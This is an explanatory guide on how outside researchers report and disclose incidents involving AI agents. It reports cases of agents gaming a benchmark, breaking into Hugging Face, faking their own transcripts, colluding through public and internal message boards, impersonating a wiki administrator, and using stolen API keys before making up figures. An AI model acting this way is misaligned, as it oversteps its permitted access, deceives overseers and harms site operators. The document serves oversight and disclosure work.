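In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says he expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. The Transluce reports do describe such cases.

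The SAFE exchange is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Its backers are relying instead on the security industry's habit of sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused many of the known incidents, were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the exchange as a request for comments, so researchers shouldn't count on it for an urgent report.

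### What a channel for outsiders would need

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It compares the systems on seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

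They find that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because companies report less openly to an agency that can fine them. Outside researchers have less reason to hold back, since they are not reporting their own mistakes. But if their reports led straight to fines, developers would have a reason to withhold the records needed to explain what happened. It would make sense for outsiders to report to a body that cannot punish developers, and for a regulator to handle complaints separately.

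Good evidence supports letting more people report. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added detail to another 7%. Knowledge of agent incidents is at least as scattered as knowledge of these collisions, so an outsider's report is most useful if someone can match it with the records of the site operator, the relay service and the developer.

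A channel for outsiders should accept safety, rights and security incidents through one form, because an outsider may not know which kind she has found. It should also take failed attempts. Reporting should stay voluntary for her, but developers should have to answer when staff ask whether an agent was theirs. Her identity should be confidential by default, with full anonymity as an option. Staff would need to confirm receipt, warn the affected site, contact the likely developer and tell the reporter what they had done. These are judgements based on the framework, since Wei and Heim don't design a channel specifically for people who find other people's agents.

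The closest working attempt is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026. It grew out of a campaign for better protection of independent researchers and a shared reporting system, which Longpre and Appel (2025) helped to launch in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Anyone can describe a flaw or incident using six required fields and up to 30 optional ones (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The tool then identifies which developers, public coordinators and incident databases should receive the report. This could save a lot of time, since reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can otherwise take a day or more.

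FLARE-AI suits agent incidents well because it accepts a broad range of problems and doesn't make the reporter classify them first. But at its release it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also routes reports according to the AI system involved, so the researcher still has to warn the affected website herself. Public incident databases are even less suited to urgent cases. Wei and Heim note that these databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident.

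### When to go to an authority

The researcher should normally tell the site operator and the likely deployer first, because they can act fastest. If people may be in danger, she should call the police or emergency services before anyone else, because a cyber centre can help secure the system but can't protect someone in immediate danger. This would apply if an agent were changing settings at a hospital or a water plant, or had sent someone a threat. She should then call the operator without waiting for officials to reply.

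Exposed personal data is a reason to contact an authority soon, but the researcher should usually contact the operator first, because only the operator can take the data offline. If the operator doesn't answer, she should try the hosting company and the national cyber centre, as in any ongoing intrusion. The data protection authority comes next, since it is better at investigating organisations than at stopping an exposure quickly. Once the operator is handling the incident, she can ask whether it has reported the breach. If it refuses to look into the exposure, she should tell the data protection authority herself.

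Several victims are a stronger reason to report early. A researcher who finds the same agents at 30 small libraries can't properly help every library, but a national response team can send one alert and pass details to teams abroad. As a rule of thumb, if there are more than about five operators, or they are in more than one country, she should contact the team at the same time as the operators. She can send the team a table of sites and times and let it take over the less urgent calls.

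If an operator ignores a warning about an old incident and the reminders that follow, the researcher should report it to the national cyber centre. If a developer ignores a warning, the right agency depends on where the developer does business and what went wrong. A researcher can reasonably report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the EU AI Office. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53. A developer that investigates and denies responsibility hasn't ignored the warning, even if the researcher finds the denial unconvincing.

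Researchers should occasionally report to an authority instead of the operator, such as when the agents may be able to read the operator's email or the operator has threatened to sue over an earlier notice. In either case, a cyber response team can pass on the warning through its own contacts.

The agent's failed attempt to break into the statistics site doesn't call for any of these reports. The usual notices to the operator and the likely developer are enough. A near-miss report to the national cyber centre would be helpful but optional. The case for reporting would be stronger if the same requests turned up at a dozen other agencies.

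### Reasons to hold back

Governments can delay publication. An official's request to wait doesn't usually bind a researcher in a democracy, but a court order does, and so can a condition attached to legal protection, such as Belgium's requirement that officials consent to publication. China's 2021 rules forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A researcher should check for such rules before filing a report, and include her planned publication date in it.

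Agencies may also handle compulsory reports before voluntary ones, and they may not be allowed to tell an outsider what they have done. So a report to an authority should never replace a call to someone who can stop the harm, and silence from an agency doesn't mean it has warned the operator.

The report could also expose the researcher to legal risk, because it gives officials a dated account of what she did. If she has sent even one request to the affected site, logged in to anything or kept other people's data, she should talk to a lawyer before reporting, unless someone is in danger. A lawyer can also submit the report without naming her. Knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency is a crime, though an honest mistake isn't, so she should make clear which of her statements are inferences. Other people may be able to obtain what she sends under freedom-of-information laws,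 so she should leave out personal data and working details of the attack unless the agency asks for them and offers a secure way to send them.

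## Using the developer's private records, and staying independent

A developer that ran an agent itself can let outside researchers read its private records, including the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool logs, and tell them why it ran the agent. This can answer questions that public traces leave open, but the developer's terms may limit what the researchers investigate and publish.

### Questions that public traces leave open

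It matters whether a run was for training or testing, because only training changes the model. If the agents on DseWiki were in training, they may have been rewarded for sharing answers, which would make them more likely to do it again. collusion.wiki could not establish which it was. Only OpenAI can settle that, along with Willison's question of how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. He suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so that new agents didn't have to discover the site themselves.

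Private records can also correct the obvious explanation of a public event. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark was scored.

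The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Its authors estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the strings without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version never made that check. So the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past a check that apparently didn't exist, which Hugging Face's logs alone could not have shown.

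### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The Decoder reports that METR had just proposed that such investigations also examine how training produced an agent's motives. The agreed scope excluded that question, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

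The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

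OpenAI had selected the early transcripts, so the investigators needed to know what was missing. Their test is worth copying. They picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, they found it for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. In that set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for nearly all the rest.

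The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, for example by replacing a command's real output with invented text. At least 96 transcripts contained fakes, and all the fakes they found were small tests. The investigators would have missed them if they had stopped after the planned two days.

The investigators also found that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds but joined in because their peers were doing it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

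METR still can't rule out more subtle fakes. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that stored the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in a way that matters, but researchers need to check private logs just as they do public ones.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. A researcher in this position should ask permission to have a different developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts.

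### What OpenAI could change

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The front page of the public report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

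OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement while drafting and editing. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

That footnote supports a criticism by David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* as saying that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that the group has to stay on good terms with the company. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

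Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, made a harsher comparison, to a crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is fair about the shortage of time and the missing model, but it understates how much evidence the investigators had. By the end, they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board during the period.

The public also got much more information than it would have from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report was 37 pages long, while METR's, published the same day, was 91. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR's assessment informed the company's own analysis.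 METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### The wiki missing from both reports

Neither final report explicitly mentions DseWiki, as collusion.wiki points out. The agents had all but stopped posting there by 22 June, four days before the period that METR could examine. METR does record that OpenAI researchers had told it about improvised message boards dating from at least May, and that OpenAI had described some of these at a security conference. Readers could therefore have known that agents were improvising message boards, but not that they had done so on a public website.

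*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a cover-up. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also left the wiki out of a 31 August letter to members of Congress, although he thinks one of their questions clearly asked about such incidents. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the accusation was about executives.

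OpenAI said it had treated misaligned behaviour mostly as a research matter, to be covered in its research publications, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was a security breach, so it went through the usual incident process and became public quickly. OpenAI added that the industry had no standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and promised to publish a framework. As for the dates, it told METR that it had chosen 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal system the agents later used as a message board. METR's remit did not include checking this.

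OpenAI's account could explain why it announced nothing in June. It is much less convincing for late August, when outsiders were finishing a report on how the company's agents coordinated through a message board and the company already knew of another such board. The public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone meant to mislead the investigators. Nolan adds that the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. If the report arrived before the researchers published on 4 September, OpenAI had at least told a regulator about the wiki, though not the public.

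Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the earlier activity. That is hard to establish, because OpenAI staff already knew about the wiki. Disclosure could have prevented the attack only by creating enough outside pressure to change the company's tests in about two weeks.

### Choosing between public and private evidence

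The two investigations looked at similar behaviour by agents from the same company, under very different conditions.

| | collusion.wiki | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 18,000 public posts, plus edit and page-view records | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Who set the scope | The researchers | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions |
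| Can readers check it? | Yes, using the released data | Only through quotations, paraphrases and statistics |
| Main gaps | The agents' reasoning and the purpose of the run | Events outside the dates, and how training led to the behaviour |

A complete set of messages would not have made up for the missing transcripts. On their second visit to OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators had the whole message board but only about 285 transcripts, and they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could see which agents had read a message and what those agents did next.

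Private access is therefore most useful for questions about motive or coordination. Public evidence is better for establishing that something happened, because the developer can't withhold it. The advantage of private access may also shrink. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much could be learned about misbehaviour from the written reasoning of Astra, its newest model at the time.

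A researcher can use both public evidence and the developer's private records, provided she works from the public evidence first. Before she signs an agreement with the developer, she should save and date that evidence, write up what it shows and warn anyone at risk. The agreement should state that it doesn't restrict anything she already had.

### Terms to settle before accepting access

METR's published terms are a useful test of what an outsider should ask for.

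| Term | What to ask for | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The right to follow evidence beyond the first dates and questions | Seven questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Named exclusions | A written list of related incidents that the developer knows about but is leaving out | A clear list of excluded subjects, which didn't name the wiki |
| Freedom to publish | A fixed date after which she can publish without approval | Publication on the same day as OpenAI, four weeks after the agreement |
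| Developer's review | Removals only for security or privacy, and the right to say that something is missing | OpenAI could also remove trade secrets; the two sides agreed on how to describe removals |
| Preservation of logs | A copy made on the first day, and a model that she can still test | A board copied a week after the attack, and no access to the main model |
| Payment | None, or a published sum that doesn't depend on the findings | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

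A developer with nothing to hide loses little by providing the list of exclusions. If METR had obtained one, OpenAI would have had to either name the wiki or leave it off a written list. A developer is more likely to fight over trade secrets. The researcher can give way on these if she can still tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it affects her conclusions. She could also record every change the developer requests and publish the number she accepted.

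An independent researcher has less bargaining power than METR. If a developer won't let her reveal that it removed something, she should decline the access and work from public traces. She should also refuse any term that could stop her from warning a site operator about a continuing risk.

Most of these terms don't arise for Transluce's reports on government websites, because it didn't need a developer's permission to read public archives. Payment and other ties to developers still matter. On a fundraising page, Transluce says that developers have used its systems to align models including Claude 4, and cites endorsements from an OpenAI co-founder and an Anthropic researcher. These ties don't show bias, and its September reports were unflattering to OpenAI. Transluce publishes an independence policy, and readers should check whether it covers money from developers and who makes the decisions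 when an investigation concerns a company that uses Transluce's tools.

### The researcher's own conflicts of interest

Organisations disagree about whether taking a developer's money is a problem. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. But it competes with them for staff, so its researchers may be investigating a future employer. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies so that charitable money doesn't subsidise them, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence.

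Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Assessors would then depend less on money from the company they are assessing, although they could still depend on the industry as a whole. Until such a fund exists, readers should at least expect assessors to disclose who funds them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* is a good model because it names clients, including xAI and Anthropic, and describes the work for each.

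Employees of security companies have a different interest, since an alarming finding can bring in customers. They also often have the skills to investigate quickly, as Asymmetric Security did in 48 hours. Ignoring their work would be wasteful, but someone with nothing to sell should check how severe they say the problem is.

Advocacy can also colour a finding. Within days of METR's report, one of its investigators, Ajeya Cotra, published her own account of the attack. The newsletter Platformer reports that this account and another fed a debate about whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to pace AI development. Investigators are entitled to opinions on policy, and people who worry about AI are the most likely to do this work in their spare time. They should keep recommendations separate from findings, so that readers who reject the recommendations can still use the findings.

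The reward for being first can tempt even researchers with no money or cause at stake to publish too early, as may have happened with the preliminary report on the Tencent agents. Sharing credit, as Kitts and colleagues did in the RubyGems case, reduces the pressure to rush.

A declaration of interests can be short:

> I work for a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. The developer gave me free use of its model but no money. I have publicly supported mandatory incident reporting. A reviewer with no connection to my employer or the developer checked the evidence for each attribution.

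## What to publish and when

A researcher who has warned the people affected still has to decide what to tell everyone else and when. With software flaws, researchers usually set a deadline after which they publish.

### Why software flaws have deadlines

A deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to act while leaving time for a fix. It works only if the vendor believes the finder will keep to it.

The two best-known deadlines come from CERT/CC and Google's Project Zero. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between finders and vendors, while Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software. Other organisations have recently chosen much shorter deadlines.

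| Organisation | Normal wait before publication | Details |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Applies whether or not there is a patch |
| Project Zero | 90 days | If the vendor patches in time, technical details follow 30 days after the patch |
| GNOME, a Linux desktop project | 30 days, down from 90 | Reports from 1 August 2026 |
| Linux kernel | None | Reports that appear to be AI-generated |
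| Anthropic | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |

GNOME's old disclosure deadline never suited the project, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window*. Michael Catanzaro, who tracks GNOME's security reports, found that maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline. The Linux kernel's developers reason that attackers probably already know about any flaw an AI can find, but Catanzaro considers immediate disclosure too harsh on maintainers, who might rush a fix.

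Anthropic shortened its deadline because models now help to write fixes and different models increasingly find the same flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The second reason can matter a lot. Suppose the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is 0.1% a day. The chance that someone has found it within 90 days is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9%, compared with 3% within 30 days. If the daily chance rises to 1%, those figures become 60% and 26%, so somebody else will probably find the flaw before a 90-day deadline expires.

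Some fixes can't be ready in 30 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the vendor is making progress, and the company will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure. Anthropic has also let some serious reports run past its existing 90-day deadline, and is now giving those maintainers another 30 days. This patience may be justified, but a vendor that has seen one deadline slip may not take the next one seriously.

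### Which reasons apply to an agent's conduct

A publication deadline puts pressure on a company to respond, whether the report concerns a software flaw or a misbehaving agent. A developer that knows the publication date can't keep the problem quiet by not answering. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including the RubyGems attack, only after third parties made them public.

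Only some of what a researcher finds needs to be kept from attackers. The text of an attack on a school statistics site might help someone break into it, but the number of requests that agents sent to the site doesn't.

The deadlines used for disclosing software flaws can be too long when agents misbehave. There may be no patch to wait for, and the same agents may have visited other sites, whose operators can check only while they still have logs. Many of those logs will be gone before a 90-day deadline, or even a 30-day one, runs out.

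Publication can also bring other cases to light. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that five days after the DseWiki report came out, independent researchers had found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other sites, including public text-sharing services and several universities' link shorteners. Reuters reviewed findings from six researchers and groups, three of whom had shared theirs privately, and described the behaviour as in some respects "closer to spam" than to hacking. If the original researchers had waited 90 days to publish, most of those sites would probably have learned of the activity much later, if at all.

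The main argument for waiting is that the operator needs time to check its systems before journalists call and curious readers arrive. Publishing while agents are still running can also spoil the evidence, as it may have done with the Amap agents. But a delay of a few days is usually enough to avoid both problems.

### Separate dates for the flaw, the incident and the method

A researcher with a single publication date for the whole report has to either reveal a weakness too early or keep an incident quiet for too long. It is better to set separate dates for the flaw in the site, the fact of the incident and the agent's method. Project Zero has been trying something similar since July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details.

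**The flaw in the site.** If the flaw is in software that other sites also run, the ordinary disclosure deadline applies, starting when the maintainers receive the report. If agents have already exploited it, the researcher should use a shorter limit, such as Anthropic's seven days. Full technical details can wait until 30 days after the patch, so that other sites have time to install it. If the flaw exists on only one website, nobody else has to install a patch, so the researcher has no need to publish the details before the operator fixes it, and often little reason to afterwards.

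**The fact of the incident** covers which site the agents used, when, how heavily, and what they seem to have obtained. The researcher can reasonably publish this a week after the operator confirms receiving the notice, or later if the operator is a volunteer who asks for more time. If nobody replies, two weeks from the first notice is long enough to wait. The researcher can leave out the site's name if the weakness may still be open or the operator is a private person who wants to stay anonymous. The developer doesn't need more time than the operator and shouldn't be able to veto publication.

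The developer and the affected operators need the working details of the agent's method straight away. The public needs to know what kind of limit failed, for instance that agents meant only to read the internet found a way to write on it. The researcher should publish the exact steps only after someone has blocked the method. If many neglected sites share a weakness, the steps may have to stay private permanently. Withholding them makes it harder for other people to build defences, but the researcher can share the details with those people individually.

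These waiting times are judgement calls, and an ongoing attack is a reason to shorten them. If nobody has stopped the agents, an early public announcement may be the only way to warn the next site's operators.

### The dispute over DseWiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen apparently found the agents' posts on DseWiki in late August 2026, though that date is unconfirmed. Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) reports that only a small circle of researchers knew about the posts before 4 September. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*, the four gave their research exclusively to Reuters. They published collusion.wiki the same day as the Reuters story.

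OpenAI asked to see the report before publication. Reuters and the researchers refused, and a company spokesperson said that OpenAI couldn't meaningfully respond to findings it hadn't been able to review, Mint reports. OpenAI did dispute a claim by Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, that some of the activity amounted to a hacking attempt. It based this on its own analysis of the material, so it had evidently seen some of the evidence.

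Both descriptions fit part of the record. The agents looked for weaknesses in the site and created an account with almost the same name as an administrator's, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. "Hacking attempt" seems a fair description of some of that, but most of the posts were messages about lookup tasks. The researchers could have avoided some of the argument by counting the attempted attacks separately from the messages.

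On 5 September OpenAI confirmed on X that the agents were its own but did not comment on the details. It said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed one standard, the EU's code of practice. But a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm, and reports under the code go to officials, not to the public. OpenAI was right that there was a gap, but the gap doesn't explain its silence very well, since a company can publish without being required to.

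#### Was the site's owner consulted?

Helmut Leitner, a software developer in Graz, Austria, owns DseWiki. He told the radio station Ö1 that a swarm of OpenAI agents had used several of his open wikis, according to Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten*. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* quotes a notice on DseWiki's front page in which he says agents had targeted the wiki heavily in recent months.

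It is unclear whether the researchers consulted the wiki's owner before they published. The wiki's moderator began deleting the posts in June, but may not have known that they came from a major AI company or that an international news agency was about to write about them. The owner of an open wiki may need time to decide whether to keep letting anyone edit it, because publicity can attract imitators.

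Three of the four researchers did talk to both affected services before publishing their RubyGems report a week later. For DseWiki, one sentence giving the date they told Leitner, or explaining why they hadn't, would have settled the matter.

### Letting the developer read the report first

A developer has records that can show a researcher is wrong, as Tencent's may have done in the Amap case. The company may also notice a working password or an unfixed flaw that the researcher has missed. A false accusation against a named company spreads much faster than its correction, so checking with the company before publishing is fair to it and protects the researcher's reputation.

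Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent among developers when they exchanged results before publishing tests of each other's models, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Each company had something to lose if it treated the other badly, but an independent researcher doesn't have that protection.

The case against notifying a developer before publication is that it can use the extra time for its own benefit. It can announce a milder version first, send lawyers, or ask for one more week. Even METR changed its tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. In the DseWiki case, OpenAI staff had apparently been looking at the wiki since June, and the company didn't need an outside report to investigate its own agents. The agents had also stopped long before publication, so withholding the report didn't prolong any harm.

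OpenAI confirmed the main attribution a day later, which suggests that the researchers didn't need its help to get it right. They were partly lucky, since they couldn't have known how the company would answer. On balance, their refusal to hand over the full report was defensible, but telling the developer nothing would be a poor general rule.

A researcher can send the developer the claims about its agents without sending the draft. Two or three working days are enough for a reply if the message includes the times and sites involved, the evidence that the agents are the developer's, and the publication date. She should publish the developer's reply, or link to it, even if she disagrees with it. If the developer points to a specific error or a continuing danger, she can delay the affected part and publish the rest on schedule.

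The same applies when a news organisation gets the story first. Reuters could ask outside experts to review the material, and could question a company that might have ignored four researchers. But an exclusive ties publication to the news organisation's schedule, so the agreement should let the researcher warn anyone at risk at any time.

In Stanford HAI's *A framework to report AI's flaws*, Longpre says that reports about AI systems tend either to disappear into a developer's inbox or to end up on social media as public shaming, and that neither ensures a fix. For now, the best alternative is probably a short private message to the developer that gives a fixed publication date.

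### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published its promised rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They cover behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

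OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation.

The framework came with reports on six cases. In one, agents told to use only local files uploaded them to a public file-sharing site. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another, in which a model searching for a company's earnings looked for exposed API keys, used them without authorisation, and then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to report together. The oldest case dated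 from October 2025 and was reported about eleven months later.

Six business days would be much better than that. OpenAI has also said it will publish some cases before fully solving the problem, which removes a common excuse for delay. But the time limits are weakest where outsiders most need them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the track for large investigations is particularly for cases involving third parties, and that it would have included the Hugging Face attack. It might well have included DseWiki too. The owners of affected websites are therefore the least able to predict when OpenAI will say anything publicly.

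Complex investigations take time, and METR's findings changed as it saw more records. OpenAI could still promise to announce any third-party incident within a fixed number of days and explain the causes later.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI decides for itself whether to disclose. Ten days before the framework appeared, Mowshowitz argued that disclosure of such events has to be mandatory and can't be left to companies. This objection still applies, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI makes the important judgements itself. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

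OpenAI also warned that the six reports didn't cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs. So if a researcher finds agents on a website and OpenAI has published nothing about them, she shouldn't take that as evidence that they belong to someone else. She can ask the company which track the case is on, but should set her own publication date.

### How long companies have taken

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) came with the exact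 model and version.

The ledger is a useful start, but Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject and chose which incidents to count. The ledger also counts from the agent's first action, which combines the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to disclose it. On DseWiki, OpenAI's confirmation came 104 days after the agents' first successful post and 76 days after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. Only the shorter interval is of much use for judging the company's willingness to speak.

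The true median is probably higher than 70 days, because the ledger doesn't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. If companies had kept 20 more incidents quiet for over 70 days, for example, the median of all 79 would be the 40th-shortest delay instead of the 30th.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that the right time depends on the type of incident and how long the weaknesses take to fix. The median is therefore a poor target for researchers, who can help more by publishing their full timelines so that anyone compiling a better ledger can separate the causes of delay.

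### Releasing the data

Published data lets other people check a finding and notice things the original researchers missed. It can also spread whatever the agents collected. Before release, a researcher should:

- redact personal details in a copy of the data;
- replace passwords, keys and login tokens with labels;
- replace working attacks with short descriptions of what each one tried to do;
- open compressed or encoded material and check that too.

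collusion.wiki found that agents had stored parts of a US education dataset in compressed form across several wiki pages. An ordinary text search wouldn't find a password in data compressed this way, so if the researcher can't decode something, she should leave it out of what she publishes and record the omission.

Hosting a copy is also better than sending readers to the original site. If 10,000 people each open five pages of a small wiki within an hour, the wiki receives about 14 requests a second, nearly 100 times the average rate at which OpenAI's page-fetching tool visited DseWiki in June. The copy should not load images or other files from the original site, because readers' browsers would then still send requests there.

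Every count needs a definition. collusion.wiki reports about 18,000 posts in total and about 17,000 apparent agent edits on DseWiki. Mint, following Reuters, reports more than 15,000 edits, and Cornelißen reports 13,400 posts. These figures may all be right if they cover different sites, periods or types of edit, but a reader who sees only the numbers could think that some are wrong.

Reuters called DseWiki a German website, and other outlets repeated the error. The wiki is in German, but Leitner runs it from Austria, as Cornelißen pointed out the next day. Anyone who relied on the early coverage to choose a national response team would have contacted the wrong one.

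A researcher who corrects her report should date the correction and show both the old and the new wording. If the correction changes an attribution, she should put it at the top of the report and send it directly to the company she named and to any journalist who used the original. If she replaces the page without noting the change, the old claim will keep circulating uncorrected.

### Editing an invented draft

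Suppose a researcher has found messages from AI agents in a county library's online events calendar. The agents have stopped. About half gave names that mention Northlake, an invented AI developer. One gained an editor's rights through a flaw in the calendar software, which other libraries also use. Her first draft needs several changes.

| Draft | Problem | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Title: "Northlake AI hacks county library" | It relies on the agents' own names, and most of the activity was posting | "AI agents left 6,200 messages in a library's calendar" |
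| "Northlake ran the agents" | Models often misidentify their maker | "About half the agents used Northlake's name. We don't know who ran them" |
| The full request that gave the agent an editor's rights | Anyone could use it against other libraries | "One agent gained editing rights through a flaw, which the software's maintainers know about" |
| A screenshot of a message containing a staff password | The password may still work | No screenshot, and a note that the library has changed the password |
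| A link to the calendar | Readers could overload it | A link to a redacted copy |
| "Northlake did not respond" | She wrote to the company only two hours earlier | "We sent Northlake our main findings on Monday and had no reply by Thursday" |

She tells the library, the maintainers and Northlake on day 0, and the library confirms receipt the same day. On day 6 the maintainers release a setting that blocks the attack, and on day 7 she publishes the incident and tells other libraries to turn the setting on. The maintainers finish a proper patch on day 24. She therefore plans to release the technical details of the flaw on day 54, but she will keep the exact request private because some libraries may never install the patch.

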